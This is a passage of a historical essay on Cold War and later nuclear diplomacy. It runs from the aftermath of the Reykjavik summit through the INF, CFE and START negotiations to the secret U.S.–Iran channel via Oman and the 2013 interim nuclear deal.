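Gorbachev then returned to missile defence. Before the triad exchange, he had asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan had said yes. Gorbachev feared that ten years of tests in space would leave the United States ready to deploy a defence just as the Soviet Union gave up its last missiles. Reagan said that researchers eventually had to test outdoors, and that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He wanted it as insurance against a future "madman" with nuclear weapons, and he offered to share it.

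Both leaders pointed to their problems at home. Reagan said his oldest supporters on the right were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that if he accepted tests in space, people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan asked him to agree as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. The American record ends with the two men gathering their papers and exchanging courtesies. In the Soviet version, Reagan also says, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

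Reagan would have lost little by promising not to deploy SDI for ten years. Nitze later found no persuasive evidence that a worthwhile system could be ready by 1994. Reagan might have lost more by accepting strict limits on testing. Gorbachev's own scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat such a defence cheaply, so he too may have overestimated what was at stake.

The two men also never established exactly what they disagreed about. The written Soviet draft prohibited tests in space. For most of the session, Gorbachev demanded a stricter ban on all testing outside a laboratory. Near the end he said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space, though in the American version of the exchange he immediately went back to the full sentence restricting tests to laboratories. Nobody asked him whether he would allow outdoor tests on the ground.

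On 30 October, less than three weeks after the summit, the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow missile defence tests in the air and at ground test sites, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton go too far in concluding that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, since he still wanted to forbid the tests in space that Reagan had refused to give up. But the new position suggests that another day of work by the experts could have narrowed the gap considerably.

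### What had Reagan agreed to?

Reagan gave the American public a simpler account the day after the summit. In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), he described an American offer to eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996. White House spokesmen meanwhile worked to change the first impression that the summit had failed. By the end of that week, aides were claiming success, according to *White House push to change impressions from the summit* (Thomas, 1986).

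Gorbachev's government said that Reagan had also agreed to give up all nuclear weapons. Nitze, who had not been in the final session, complained in December that Soviet propaganda was crediting the president with things he had never accepted. NSDD 250, a presidential directive of 3 November, ordered the government to study a world without ballistic missiles but left out what Reagan and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan told the Joint Chiefs on 19 December that the Soviets had raised the idea of abolition, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*.

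Both governments' records of the final session contradict him on the last point, although Gorbachev had publicly proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January. Reagan had not made a binding commitment, because his agreement depended on a package that Gorbachev refused to sign without the restriction to laboratories. But he had clearly told Gorbachev that he would accept the goal of abolition, and American officials were wrong to suggest that the Soviets had made this up.

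### The Joint Chiefs and the allies

Reagan had offered to abolish ballistic missiles without asking the Joint Chiefs of Staff what it would involve. They were not among the advisers who, according to the Office of the Historian, met him on Saturday evening to review the talks. At the December meeting they told him they could support halving strategic forces in five years and thought the INF terms had "great promise". They objected to abolishing the remaining ballistic missiles in the second five years. The Army would need to spend an estimated $180 billion to modernise its ground forces in time, and the Air Force and Navy would need more bombers, cruise missiles and defences against submarines.

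In a longer study finished in early 1987, the Chiefs concluded that the United States could eliminate its ballistic missiles by 1996 without extra risk or without extra cost, but not both. Their plan needed $110 billion more for strategic defences, up to $139 billion more for strategic offensive forces and about $140 billion for conventional forces. The total of about $390 billion exceeded the annual defence budget. The estimate rested partly on guesses about how Moscow would respond, and the Chiefs admitted that the conventional part was especially uncertain. Still, ballistic missiles made up nearly two-thirds of American nuclear forces, so replacing them in ten years would have been expensive under any assumptions.

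Weinberger called the cost "really quite unachievable". Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, accepted the Chiefs' advice to concentrate on the 50 per cent cut. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he recommended that Reagan stop studying the abolition of ballistic missiles unless Moscow showed some interest.

Allied governments objected because they relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe, and Reagan had offered to remove the fastest of those weapons without consulting them. Margaret Thatcher had a further interest because Britain was buying the Trident submarine missile from the United States. At Camp David on 15 November, she and Reagan agreed to give priority to an INF agreement, a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons over five years and a ban on chemical weapons. Reagan also confirmed his support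 for Britain's purchase of Trident. Their statement reaffirmed NATO's need for nuclear deterrence and did not mention abolishing ballistic missiles.

Reagan had not dropped the idea altogether. In December he told the Chiefs he had assured Thatcher that serious talks on conventional and chemical weapons would have to begin first. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) reports that in January 1987 the CIA predicted that NATO governments, especially Britain and France, would keep opposing the plan. The agency also expected China to be uneasy, because its deterrent against the Soviet Union relied entirely on ballistic missiles.

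These objections suggest that Reagan would have struggled to carry out the larger Reykjavik agreement even if he and Gorbachev had agreed on wording about laboratories. In Putnam's terms, the agreement was acceptable to both leaders but probably outside the American win-set. Savranskaya and Blanton think that overwhelming public support might have overcome the opposition. Reagan would have needed that support just as his party lost control of the Senate and the Iran–Contra scandal broke in November over secret arms sales to Iran.

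### A secret envoy who never went

In December 1986 a third party told the White House that Dobrynin, by then back in Moscow, wanted an American to come there secretly to discuss an arms deal. According to the Office of the Historian, the message possibly came from Gorbachev too. Reagan's advisers argued about it and decided to send Nitze and Richard Perle. Perle, now an assistant secretary of defence, was a leading sceptic of arms control and suspected Nitze of wanting to trade SDI away.

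Moscow answered that the proposal was "not what we have in mind" and that Perle's presence would make the talks pointless, and the trip never took place. Kissinger had been able to carry a private offer because he spoke only for Nixon, whereas the White House was now proposing to send envoys from opposing sides of its internal dispute.

### How much did poor preparation matter?

Reykjavik lacked the careful preparation customary for summits. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes how the Americans, with no offers prepared to meet Gorbachev's, improvised the zero ballistic missile proposal, and how the leaders then drifted through confusing exchanges towards abolishing all strategic weapons. The records support this account, showing that Reagan misunderstood which weapons the Soviets wanted to eliminate, which two presidential advisers or a marshal could have cleared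 up beforehand.

Better preparation would not have removed the disagreement over SDI, which Reagan and Gorbachev had already argued about in Geneva. It could have shown them how much SDI testing each really needed to permit or forbid. But it would also have involved the Joint Chiefs and the allies, who would probably have stopped the abolition proposals before Reagan left Washington.

The summit ended on Sunday evening without an agreement, but several terms the two sides had settled earlier that weekend reappeared in the treaties of 1987 and 1991.

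| Reykjavik | Later result |
|---|---|
| 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles each | The main ceilings of START, 1991 |
| Bombs and short-range missiles on a bomber count as one warhead | Kept in START |
| No intermediate-range missiles in Europe; 100 warheads each elsewhere | None anywhere, under the INF Treaty of 1987 |
| Freeze on missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometres | INF Treaty eliminated those from 500 to 1,000 kilometres |
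| Ten years without withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | Discussed in later talks but never agreed |
| No ballistic missiles, or no nuclear weapons, by 1996 | Abandoned |

The terms that survived covered weapons the delegations had been negotiating over for years. The leaders still contributed a good deal, because only Gorbachev could leave British and French forces out of the bargain or tell Akhromeyev in the middle of the night to accept equal ceilings. The abolition proposals had no such groundwork, and American officials soon set them aside.

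### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted that his package was indivisible, so the quarrel over laboratories also blocked the agreement on missiles in Europe. Early in 1987 he announced that he would sign an INF treaty without limits on SDI. This was the most important step after the summit, and he took it without a matching American concession on missile defence.

The negotiators still had to decide what to do about the remaining 100 warheads on each side. A complete ban was easier to verify, because any missile that inspectors found would be illegal, and it also met the concerns of Japan and other Asian countries about the SS-20s. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, along with shorter-range ones. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, removed another obstacle in August by promising to scrap his country's older Pershing missiles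 once the treaty had been carried out. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington in December.

The treaty eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016). ADST credits the result largely to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise to power and Moscow's wish to get rid of the Pershing IIs. These causes mattered alongside Reykjavik, and two of them predated it. Without the missiles NATO began deploying in 1983, the United States would have had little to trade.

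Rowny was glad that Nitze's 1982 plan had failed, arguing that Washington would never have obtained a satisfactory treaty if it had given up the Pershing II then. The eventual treaty was better for the West than Nitze's compromise, which would have left some SS-20s in place. But nobody in 1982 could count on a Soviet leader like Gorbachev, and the years in between brought a Soviet walkout and more than a year without talks.

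Gorbachev did not extend his 1987 concession to strategic weapons, and START had to wait until 1991.

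## Baker and Shevardnadze, 1989–1991

When George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, officials described START as 80 to 90 per cent complete, but Moscow still refused to sign it without an agreement on missile defence. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, negotiated much of what remained. They met every few months, usually with their arms control specialists close by.

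The foreign ministers handled most of the arms control business, though Bush could have used a back channel. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Record of Main Content of Conversation* (1989), Kissinger visited Gorbachev that January to discuss a confidential line between Dobrynin and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser. Gorbachev confirmed that he wanted one, and Kissinger said Bush was very interested.

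### How the ministers worked

Shevardnadze had been the Communist Party leader in Georgia and had no diplomatic experience when he replaced Gromyko in July 1985. *The Shevardnadze File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2014) describes his first meeting with George Shultz, in Helsinki that month. Shevardnadze mostly read from his notes, but with only the interpreters present he urged Shultz to hurry, saying "there is no time now to postpone solutions". By early 1988 the two were meeting every month in a small group, and specialists came in to report on their own subjects. The State Department's participant list for one session that September includes the U.S. ambassador to the nuclear testing talks.

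Baker kept this method. According to the U.S. State Department, more than 35 people were in the room when he and Shevardnadze finished three days of talks in Washington in April 1990. Among them were Marshal Akhromeyev and an American general from the Joint Chiefs' staff, as well as Richard Burt and Yuri Nazarkin, who led the START delegations in Geneva. Burt and Nazarkin presented a list of 32 issues for Geneva to resolve before the ministers met again in May. Burt said the list would push both bureaucracies to send instructions in time.

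Burt and Nazarkin had prepared this between them. Burt told Baker in his *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space* that Nazarkin had come to Washington early, on Shevardnadze's orders, to explain what the Soviet side wanted. Nazarkin confided that his government's draft statement on future talks was "empty" and that he hoped to persuade Shevardnadze not to present it.

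Baker and Shevardnadze also met privately, with an interpreter and one aide each. They then passed the results to their specialists, whereas Nixon and Kissinger had hidden the 1971 negotiation from their own delegation.

### Jackson Hole, September 1989

The Geneva delegations were still stuck on Moscow's demand, which it had also made at Reykjavik, for a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. They also disagreed about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. In September 1988, according to the U.S. State Department, Shevardnadze suggested making it a centre for international space research. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and the Secretary*, Nitze and Timbie told Shultz that, with no settlement on missile defence in sight, the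 most likely solution was for Moscow to dismantle the radar and salvage some of its investment.

A year later Shevardnadze brought Bush a letter from Gorbachev with an important but vague new position. One American official complained of "a lot of elliptical language that needs to be nailed down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Gives Bush New Arms Proposals*. Baker and Shevardnadze then flew to Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for two days of talks. The newspaper's *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported that Baker asked directly whether Moscow had dropped the link between START and missile defence, and Shevardnadze said it had. The two also argued about Afghanistan and Nicaragua for so long that they ran more than an hour over.

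Baker and Shevardnadze (1989) sent their joint statement to the United Nations in *Lettre datée du 25 septembre 1989, adressée au Secrétaire général*. Both governments accepted that they could conclude START without an agreement on missile defence, and they stopped trying to negotiate a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. Moscow, which clearly gave up more, also announced that it would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar completely. In return, Baker withdrew an American proposal to ban mobile ICBMs, provided Congress funded American ones, and promised to consider Soviet complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

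The ministers immediately disagreed about the main concession. Shevardnadze told reporters that Moscow could still leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, while Baker called the concession "unconditional". Baker noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* that the draft treaty already let either side withdraw on six months' notice to protect its supreme interests. The two sides could therefore finish START without resolving the disagreement.

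The Americans nearly revived the problem themselves. In October 1990, Burt warned Baker that asking Moscow to agree explicitly to weapons tests in orbit would amount to "reverse linkage", because Moscow would have to accept the broad American reading of the ABM Treaty to get START. The Soviet delegation formally restated its own condition in June 1991. But when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START.

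### Ottawa, February 1990

Meanwhile, NATO and the Warsaw Pact were in Vienna negotiating a treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Bush wanted to limit American and Soviet troops in Central Europe to 195,000 each and to keep up to 30,000 more Americans elsewhere on the continent. Soviet negotiators wanted equal totals. Baker and Shevardnadze failed to settle the numbers in Moscow in early February 1990 but tried again days later at a conference on aerial inspection in Ottawa.

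Shevardnadze's aide Stepanov-Mamaladze (1990) recorded in *Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze Diary* that Baker argued the Soviet Union would remain a great power on the continent even if its troops went home, whereas the United States would lose its influence if its forces went back across the ocean. Shevardnadze said he had to consult Moscow. The next morning, Stepanov-Mamaladze wrote, Moscow accepted the American numbers. According to Time's *A Rush to Sign New Accords*, Shevardnadze announced this during a discussion of Germany with the words "Oh, by the way".

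Baker made no matching concession on troops. But Shevardnadze also needed a forum in which Moscow could influence German unification, and the ministers agreed in Ottawa that the two German states would negotiate the external aspects of unification with the four wartime allies. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet CFE negotiator, called this agreement and the one on troops the "floats" of Soviet policy on Germany. Baker and Shevardnadze met five times that day, which helped them move quickly, but the diary does not show that they explicitly traded one agreement for the other.

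The troop ceilings soon became irrelevant. By the autumn Moscow had agreed to withdraw all its forces from Germany, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the CFE Treaty limited equipment instead of troops.

### The cruise missile compromises

Disputes over cruise missiles had delayed START since the failed attempt to finish it in 1988. The delegations disagreed about the range at which an air-launched missile should count and how many bombers should benefit from a generous counting rule. Moscow also wanted limits on sea-launched missiles and a way to tell nuclear ones from conventional ones, but Washington said nobody could verify such limits.

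In February 1990 Baker lowered the proposed range for air-launched missiles from 1,500 to 800 kilometres, but Moscow wanted 600. Nazarkin warned Burt in April that without a quick agreement the Soviet military might try to take back other parts of the treaty. The ministers failed to agree that week, but Shevardnadze soon sent his deputy, Viktor Karpov, to discuss missile ranges with Baker, as the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation* (1990) shows.

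On 18 May Gorbachev received Baker, Shevardnadze and their delegations in the Kremlin. According to the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation* (1990), he hoped to settle some issues immediately and give out "home assignments" on the rest. In a report to Bush that the Office of the Historian has published, Baker said they had settled the main points:

- The generous counting rule would cover 150 American bombers, and any others would count according to the number of missiles they could actually carry.
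- Each side could have 880 nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. Moscow dropped its demand for a way to distinguish them from conventional missiles, in return for an American promise to keep exploring verification.
- Baker accepted the Soviet position on the range of air-launched missiles, provided the treaty exempted Tacit Rainbow, an American conventional missile for attacking radars.

In the final treaty, each of those 150 bombers counted as ten warheads but could carry twenty missiles. All 150 together could therefore carry 3,000 missiles but counted as 1,500 warheads. The two governments put the limit on sea-launched missiles in separate political declarations, so it was not legally binding.

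After the Kremlin meeting, Soviet officials added technical conditions to the exemption for Tacit Rainbow. Baker complained that Gorbachev had mentioned no conditions and that the military was endangering the whole package. He then sent Shevardnadze a letter confirming that the missile would remain non-nuclear and stating its range. According to the U.S. State Department, Shevardnadze accepted these answers and dropped the three remaining conditions before Baker left Moscow. Baker asked the Soviets for a similar letter promising not to turn the Backfire into an intercontinental bomber. Moscow eventually gave this assurance in a declaration outside the treaty.

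Progress stopped again that summer. In a letter reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1990), Bush told Gorbachev that talks in Moscow between Karpov and Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, had resolved no major issues and that the two sides had moved further apart on some. A White House official warned that both START and CFE might drag on indefinitely unless Bush made decisions and Baker used them in intensive talks with Shevardnadze. According to the U.S. State Department, the official also worried that Baker would have to be persuaded to use all the flexibility Bush gave him. In early October, Baker and Shevardnadze settled the main remaining CFE terms in New York.

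### The generals and the CFE Treaty

Some Soviet commanders had felt bypassed since December 1988, when Gorbachev announced large unilateral troop cuts at the United Nations. Savranskaya and Blanton note that he had not fully told some military and KGB leaders how big or how fast the cuts would be. Later that month, Shevardnadze attacked the military in front of the Politburo for contradicting the speech. Akhromeyev and other officers attended the ministers' meetings, but the General Staff did not necessarily accept what the ministers decided.

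The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The day before the signing, the governments had exchanged lists of their equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials told Bush that the Soviet list might be 20,000 to 40,000 items short.

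Most of the missing equipment had left the treaty area during the negotiations. The Soviet military had moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals and destroyed, converted or exported others. This was legal before the treaty took effect, but it undermined trust. Shevardnadze had told Baker about it in a detailed letter of 13 October. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, American intelligence concluded in January that the real discrepancy was probably only 2,000 to 3,000 items.

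The Soviet military had also assigned equipment to forces that it said the treaty did not cover.

| New assignment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | None | 1,791 | None |

All 21 other signatories rejected this reading, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. The Soviet declaration also cut the number of sites open to routine inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Grinevsky had told other diplomats in October to expect 1,600, so the generals may have withheld information from their own negotiator.

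In early December James Woolsey, the American CFE negotiator, went to Moscow to object. Shevardnadze was absent, and Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov refused to change anything. Woolsey told him that Washington would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" Shevardnadze resigned on 20 December, warning of a coming dictatorship and complaining of attacks by army colonels in parliament. His opponents also blamed him for losing Eastern Europe, so their quarrel with him was only partly about arms control. The relabelling probably also had wider causes, since CFE required large Soviet cuts just as Moscow was losing its allies.

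### Repairing CFE and finishing START

Baker announced in February 1991 that Bush would not send the CFE Treaty to the Senate. In March the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, asked Baker to reconsider the American objections, and Baker replied that 22 countries had signed and "only one has changed the rules".

In late May Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Gorbachev ordered him "not to come home without this problem being resolved". Yazov had meanwhile told him, in effect, that he would give up the disputed divisions only over his own dead body. Moiseyev offered to leave the equipment in the naval and coastal units but count it against the Soviet limits, and to remove the same number of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles elsewhere.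 Moscow could exclude 1,701 armoured vehicles in the rocket forces from the totals, partly because the Americans also wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be well guarded.

Gorbachev had chosen an envoy who, unlike Shevardnadze, could commit the General Staff. The other signatories accepted the settlement in June, although Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained that the two superpowers were settling a multilateral treaty between themselves. Moscow also pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

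In *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*, Bush then proposed finishing START the same way. His proposal built on agreements Baker and Shevardnadze had reached in Houston the previous December, less than two weeks before Shevardnadze resigned, on monitoring missile production and other matters. Gorbachev agreed in *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush* that START should come next. Bush had made completing both treaties a condition for a Moscow summit, so officials were again under pressure to finish in time for it. The negotiators finished on 29 July, and the presidents signed the treaty two days later. It kept the main ceilings from Reykjavik and survived the Soviet collapse that December, though it did not enter into force until 1994.

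### Trust or weakness?

Savranskaya and Blanton emphasize the friendship between Baker and Shevardnadze, who went fly-fishing together in Wyoming. They say it led to a real partnership by the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the Soviet economy was failing, the Warsaw Pact was falling apart, and Gorbachev badly needed lower military spending and good relations with Washington. Moscow made the larger concessions at Jackson Hole and Ottawa, and Gorbachev had made the first of them in his letter before the ministers reached Wyoming.

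Washington was under pressure too. According to the Office of the Historian, Senators John Warner and Sam Nunn warned Bush in February 1990 that Congress would not keep funding his main strategic weapons programmes without an arms control breakthrough. Baker also made concessions on cruise missiles, accepting a range far below the one he first proposed and a limit on sea-launched missiles that his government had long resisted.

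Soviet weakness explains much of what Moscow conceded, but not when or how. The Soviet Union was no stronger in September 1990, when the experts made no progress, than in May, when Baker and Shevardnadze settled the cruise missile package. Their trust was most useful after a setback, because Baker could tell Shevardnadze plainly that the military was undoing an agreement and get an answer the next day. It was not essential, since Baker finished both treaties with Bessmertnykh. Trust between ministers could speed up a bargain but could not make the Soviet army carry it out, and resolving the CFE dispute took the chief of the General Staff.

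### Cuts without a treaty

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including Yazov, tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the country was breaking up, and thousands of short-range nuclear weapons were spread across its republics. Neither START nor any other treaty covered them. On 27 September, after about three weeks of preparation, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took the bomber force off alert. He had telephoned Gorbachev that morning but did not wait for an agreement.

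Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar cuts to Soviet tactical weapons. He also took bombers off alert, promised to reduce strategic warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 allowed by START, and suspended nuclear tests for a year. These paired announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

Bush and Gorbachev had dealt with thousands of weapons in eight days, without bargaining over definitions or asking the Senate for approval. Bush's order also removed nuclear cruise missiles from American ships, 16 months after Baker had negotiated the limit of 880. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the Navy's narrow interests had delayed START for years over missiles with little strategic value. The quick withdrawal of these missiles partly supports that criticism, but Bush was acting after the coup, when securing Soviet warheads mattered more than keeping American ones.

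The initiatives had no inspections, agreed definitions or required exchange of figures, and either government could legally reverse its cuts. American officials later complained that Russia had not destroyed all the ground-launched warheads it had promised to. Russia disagreed, and the United States had no right to inspect the storage sites.

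## The secret channel to Iran and the summits with North Korea

In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev could announce cuts without a negotiated text because each was giving up weapons he already controlled. Later presidents wanted Iran and North Korea to accept limits that the United States would not share, which was much harder to achieve through parallel announcements. In 2013 Barack Obama's envoys drafted most of an agreement with Iran in secret before foreign ministers took it up. Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019 before their officials had agreed on what either side would give up.

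### The Omani go-betweens

Iran negotiated openly with six powers, the permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, but Iran insisted it had a right to continue. The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations. Jake Sullivan, one of the Americans who opened the secret channel, told Harvard Kennedy School that for years the two governments had dealt with each other through third parties or by "passing paper back and forth".

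Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, was on good terms with both the United States and Iran. His envoy Salem al-Ismaily, a businessman, helped free three American hikers from an Iranian prison in 2010 and 2011 and also carried messages about possible talks.

Accounts differ on who first proposed the talks. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (2015), a radio interview with the American negotiator William Burns, credits the United States. ArcaMax's *Oman serves as a crucial back channel between Iran and the US*, which draws on Burns's memoir, reports that Iranian officials suggested a meeting through Oman in 2012. According to Informed Comment (2015), Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, remembered Omani officials bringing messages from the Obama administration, including a handwritten note that he did not take seriously at first.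 The confusion was probably useful, because when only the go-between knows who asked first, a government that fears looking weak can tell itself that it is answering an invitation.

Sullivan, who later held private talks with China for the White House, was an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in 2012. That July he left her party in Paris and flew secretly to Oman to meet Iranian officials. Puneet Talwar, who handled Iran at the White House, also attended the meeting. AP's *Low-key Obama aide at center of secret Iran talks* reports that Sullivan rejoined Clinton in Mongolia. The Iranians expected more than the Americans would give, and Sullivan had to tell Clinton this in coded language inside a yurt, according to The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019).

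Salehi said that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had allowed the talks on condition that they deal only with the nuclear programme, aim for quick and concrete results, and pursue Iran's right to enrich uranium. Even then, Iranian officials kept disagreeing about whether to talk at all. Salehi also remembered Burns leading the American team in 2012, but according to American accounts, only Sullivan and Talwar took part that year.

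Burns, the deputy secretary of state, first led a delegation to Muscat in March 2013, just after the six powers had met Iran in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and made little progress. MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013) explains that the Iranians had refused to see the Americans separately at such meetings because they feared publicity. According to AP (2013), American officials wanted only to find out whether the two countries could arrange to keep talking.

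### The concession on enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers usually want about 90. The same centrifuges can produce all of these, and the early stages take most of the effort. Making one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units of separative work, the standard measure of what centrifuges do, if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Reaching 5 per cent takes about 150 of those units, and reaching 20 per cent takes about 177 in total. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore done more than three-quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb.

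This was the technical argument for allowing Iran no enrichment at all, and the Bush administration had held to it. But Iran already knew how to build centrifuges. In a New York Times essay, Burns (2015) argued that Washington could not "wish or bomb away" that knowledge, but could limit the programme for a long time and inspect it closely.

Experts could calculate how many centrifuges would leave Iran a year away from a bomb's worth of material, but Obama had to decide whether the United States should accept any. Before the March meeting, he authorised Burns to say that Washington would explore a limited enrichment programme as part of a final agreement if Iran accepted strict limits and inspection. Khamenei had to decide whether Iran could accept a ceiling on enrichment while keeping its claimed right to it. Nixon had similarly let Kissinger make an offer in 1971 that the official delegation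 had no permission to make, but Obama also sent nuclear specialists to help turn the offer into a text.

### Rouhani and the handover

Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013, and he put the nuclear talks under a new foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. According to Al-Monitor's *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013), the secret meetings picked up after Obama and Rouhani exchanged letters in August. In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), Burns recalled that the Iranians he met under the previous president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, were very cautious and had no power to go beyond exploratory talks. Zarif's deputies, Abbas Araghchi and Majid Takht-Ravanchi, were able to negotiate.

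Sullivan gives the election less weight, calling it "not irrelevant" but "also not dispositive" in CSIS's *Online Event*. Khamenei had approved the talks a year before Rouhani won, and by Burns's figures sanctions had already halved both Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency. The election gave Khamenei negotiators who wanted an agreement and knew how to write one, and they could build on the earlier talks in Oman.

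The two teams met in Oman, Geneva and New York. ABC News counted at least five meetings in 2013, and ArcaMax's article refers to eight secret rounds. American diplomats used military planes and service lifts to avoid notice, according to Gulan Media's *Secret US-Iran Talks Paved Way for Nuke Deal*. In September the administration told Israel and the other five powers about the channel. Israeli officials said they had known for some time.

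By early November the negotiators in the secret channel had a nearly complete draft, with a few passages not yet agreed, and the Americans passed it to their partners at the official talks in Geneva. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, objected in public and warned against a "fool's game". He wanted firmer limits on the heavy-water reactor Iran was building at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and on the uranium it had already enriched to nearly 20 per cent. The six powers agreed on a tougher text, Zarif said he had to consult Tehran, and the ministers went home. They came back two weeks later and finished the interim deal in the early hours of 24 November 2013.

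### The interim deal

For six months, with the possibility of renewal, Iran agreed to:

- enrich no uranium above 5 per cent, dilute half of its stock of nearly 20 per cent, and convert the rest into an oxide that is harder to enrich further
- start no additional centrifuges, and keep its stock of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent from growing
- make no fuel for the Arak reactor and install none of its remaining major components
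- admit inspectors to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day.

In return, the six powers promised no new nuclear-related sanctions and suspended some existing ones, including those on petrochemicals, gold and cars. They also released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments. The main sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place, which gave Iran a reason to keep negotiating.

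The channel produced the basic exchange of a temporary freeze for limited and reversible relief, and most of the wording. It also produced the formula on enrichment, under which a final agreement would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme" with practical limits. The official talks added the stricter terms on Arak and tightened other passages. France had therefore improved the text, and the two-week delay did little harm. The other powers still had something to negotiate, though they would probably have resented the channel less if they had seen the draft earlier.

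The two governments described the enrichment formula differently within hours. Rouhani said the world had recognised Iran's right to enrich, and John Kerry, the secretary of state, said the text recognised no such right. Both interpretations were possible because the formula described a future programme without calling enrichment a right. This ambiguity did no harm during the interim period, since the text stated exactly how much Iran could enrich and inspectors could measure it.

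Burns noted that Iran did not cheat and the sanctions did not collapse, though critics had predicted both. He thought the two sides could not have gone straight to a full agreement, because each first had to show that it could keep a smaller promise. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in July 2015. It limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and Iran's stock to 300 kilograms, both for 15 years, and lifted most of the nuclear sanctions.

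### Who objected, and to what

The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the interim deal a "historic mistake", according to a headline in The Washington Times (2013). He wanted Iran to have no enrichment at all. Some Gulf officials objected more to how the deal was made. Nawaf Obaid, an adviser to the Saudi royal family, said this was the problem, rather than the deal itself, and complained that the Americans had lied to Riyadh and hidden things from it. It must have stung that Oman, a fellow member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, had hosted the talks.

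In the United States, the argument was about the terms and who had to approve them. In March 2015, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a deal without Congress's approval would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". The letter did not mention the Oman channel. The senators tried to weaken Obama's bargaining position in the two-level game by telling Iran directly that he could not deliver ratification.

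Congress then passed a law giving itself time to review the agreement. In September 2015, 58 senators tried to force a vote on a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 they needed. Obama had the support of the other 42, which was enough to prevent rejection but far short of the 67 votes a treaty would have needed.

Trump withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. He complained that the limits would expire and that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

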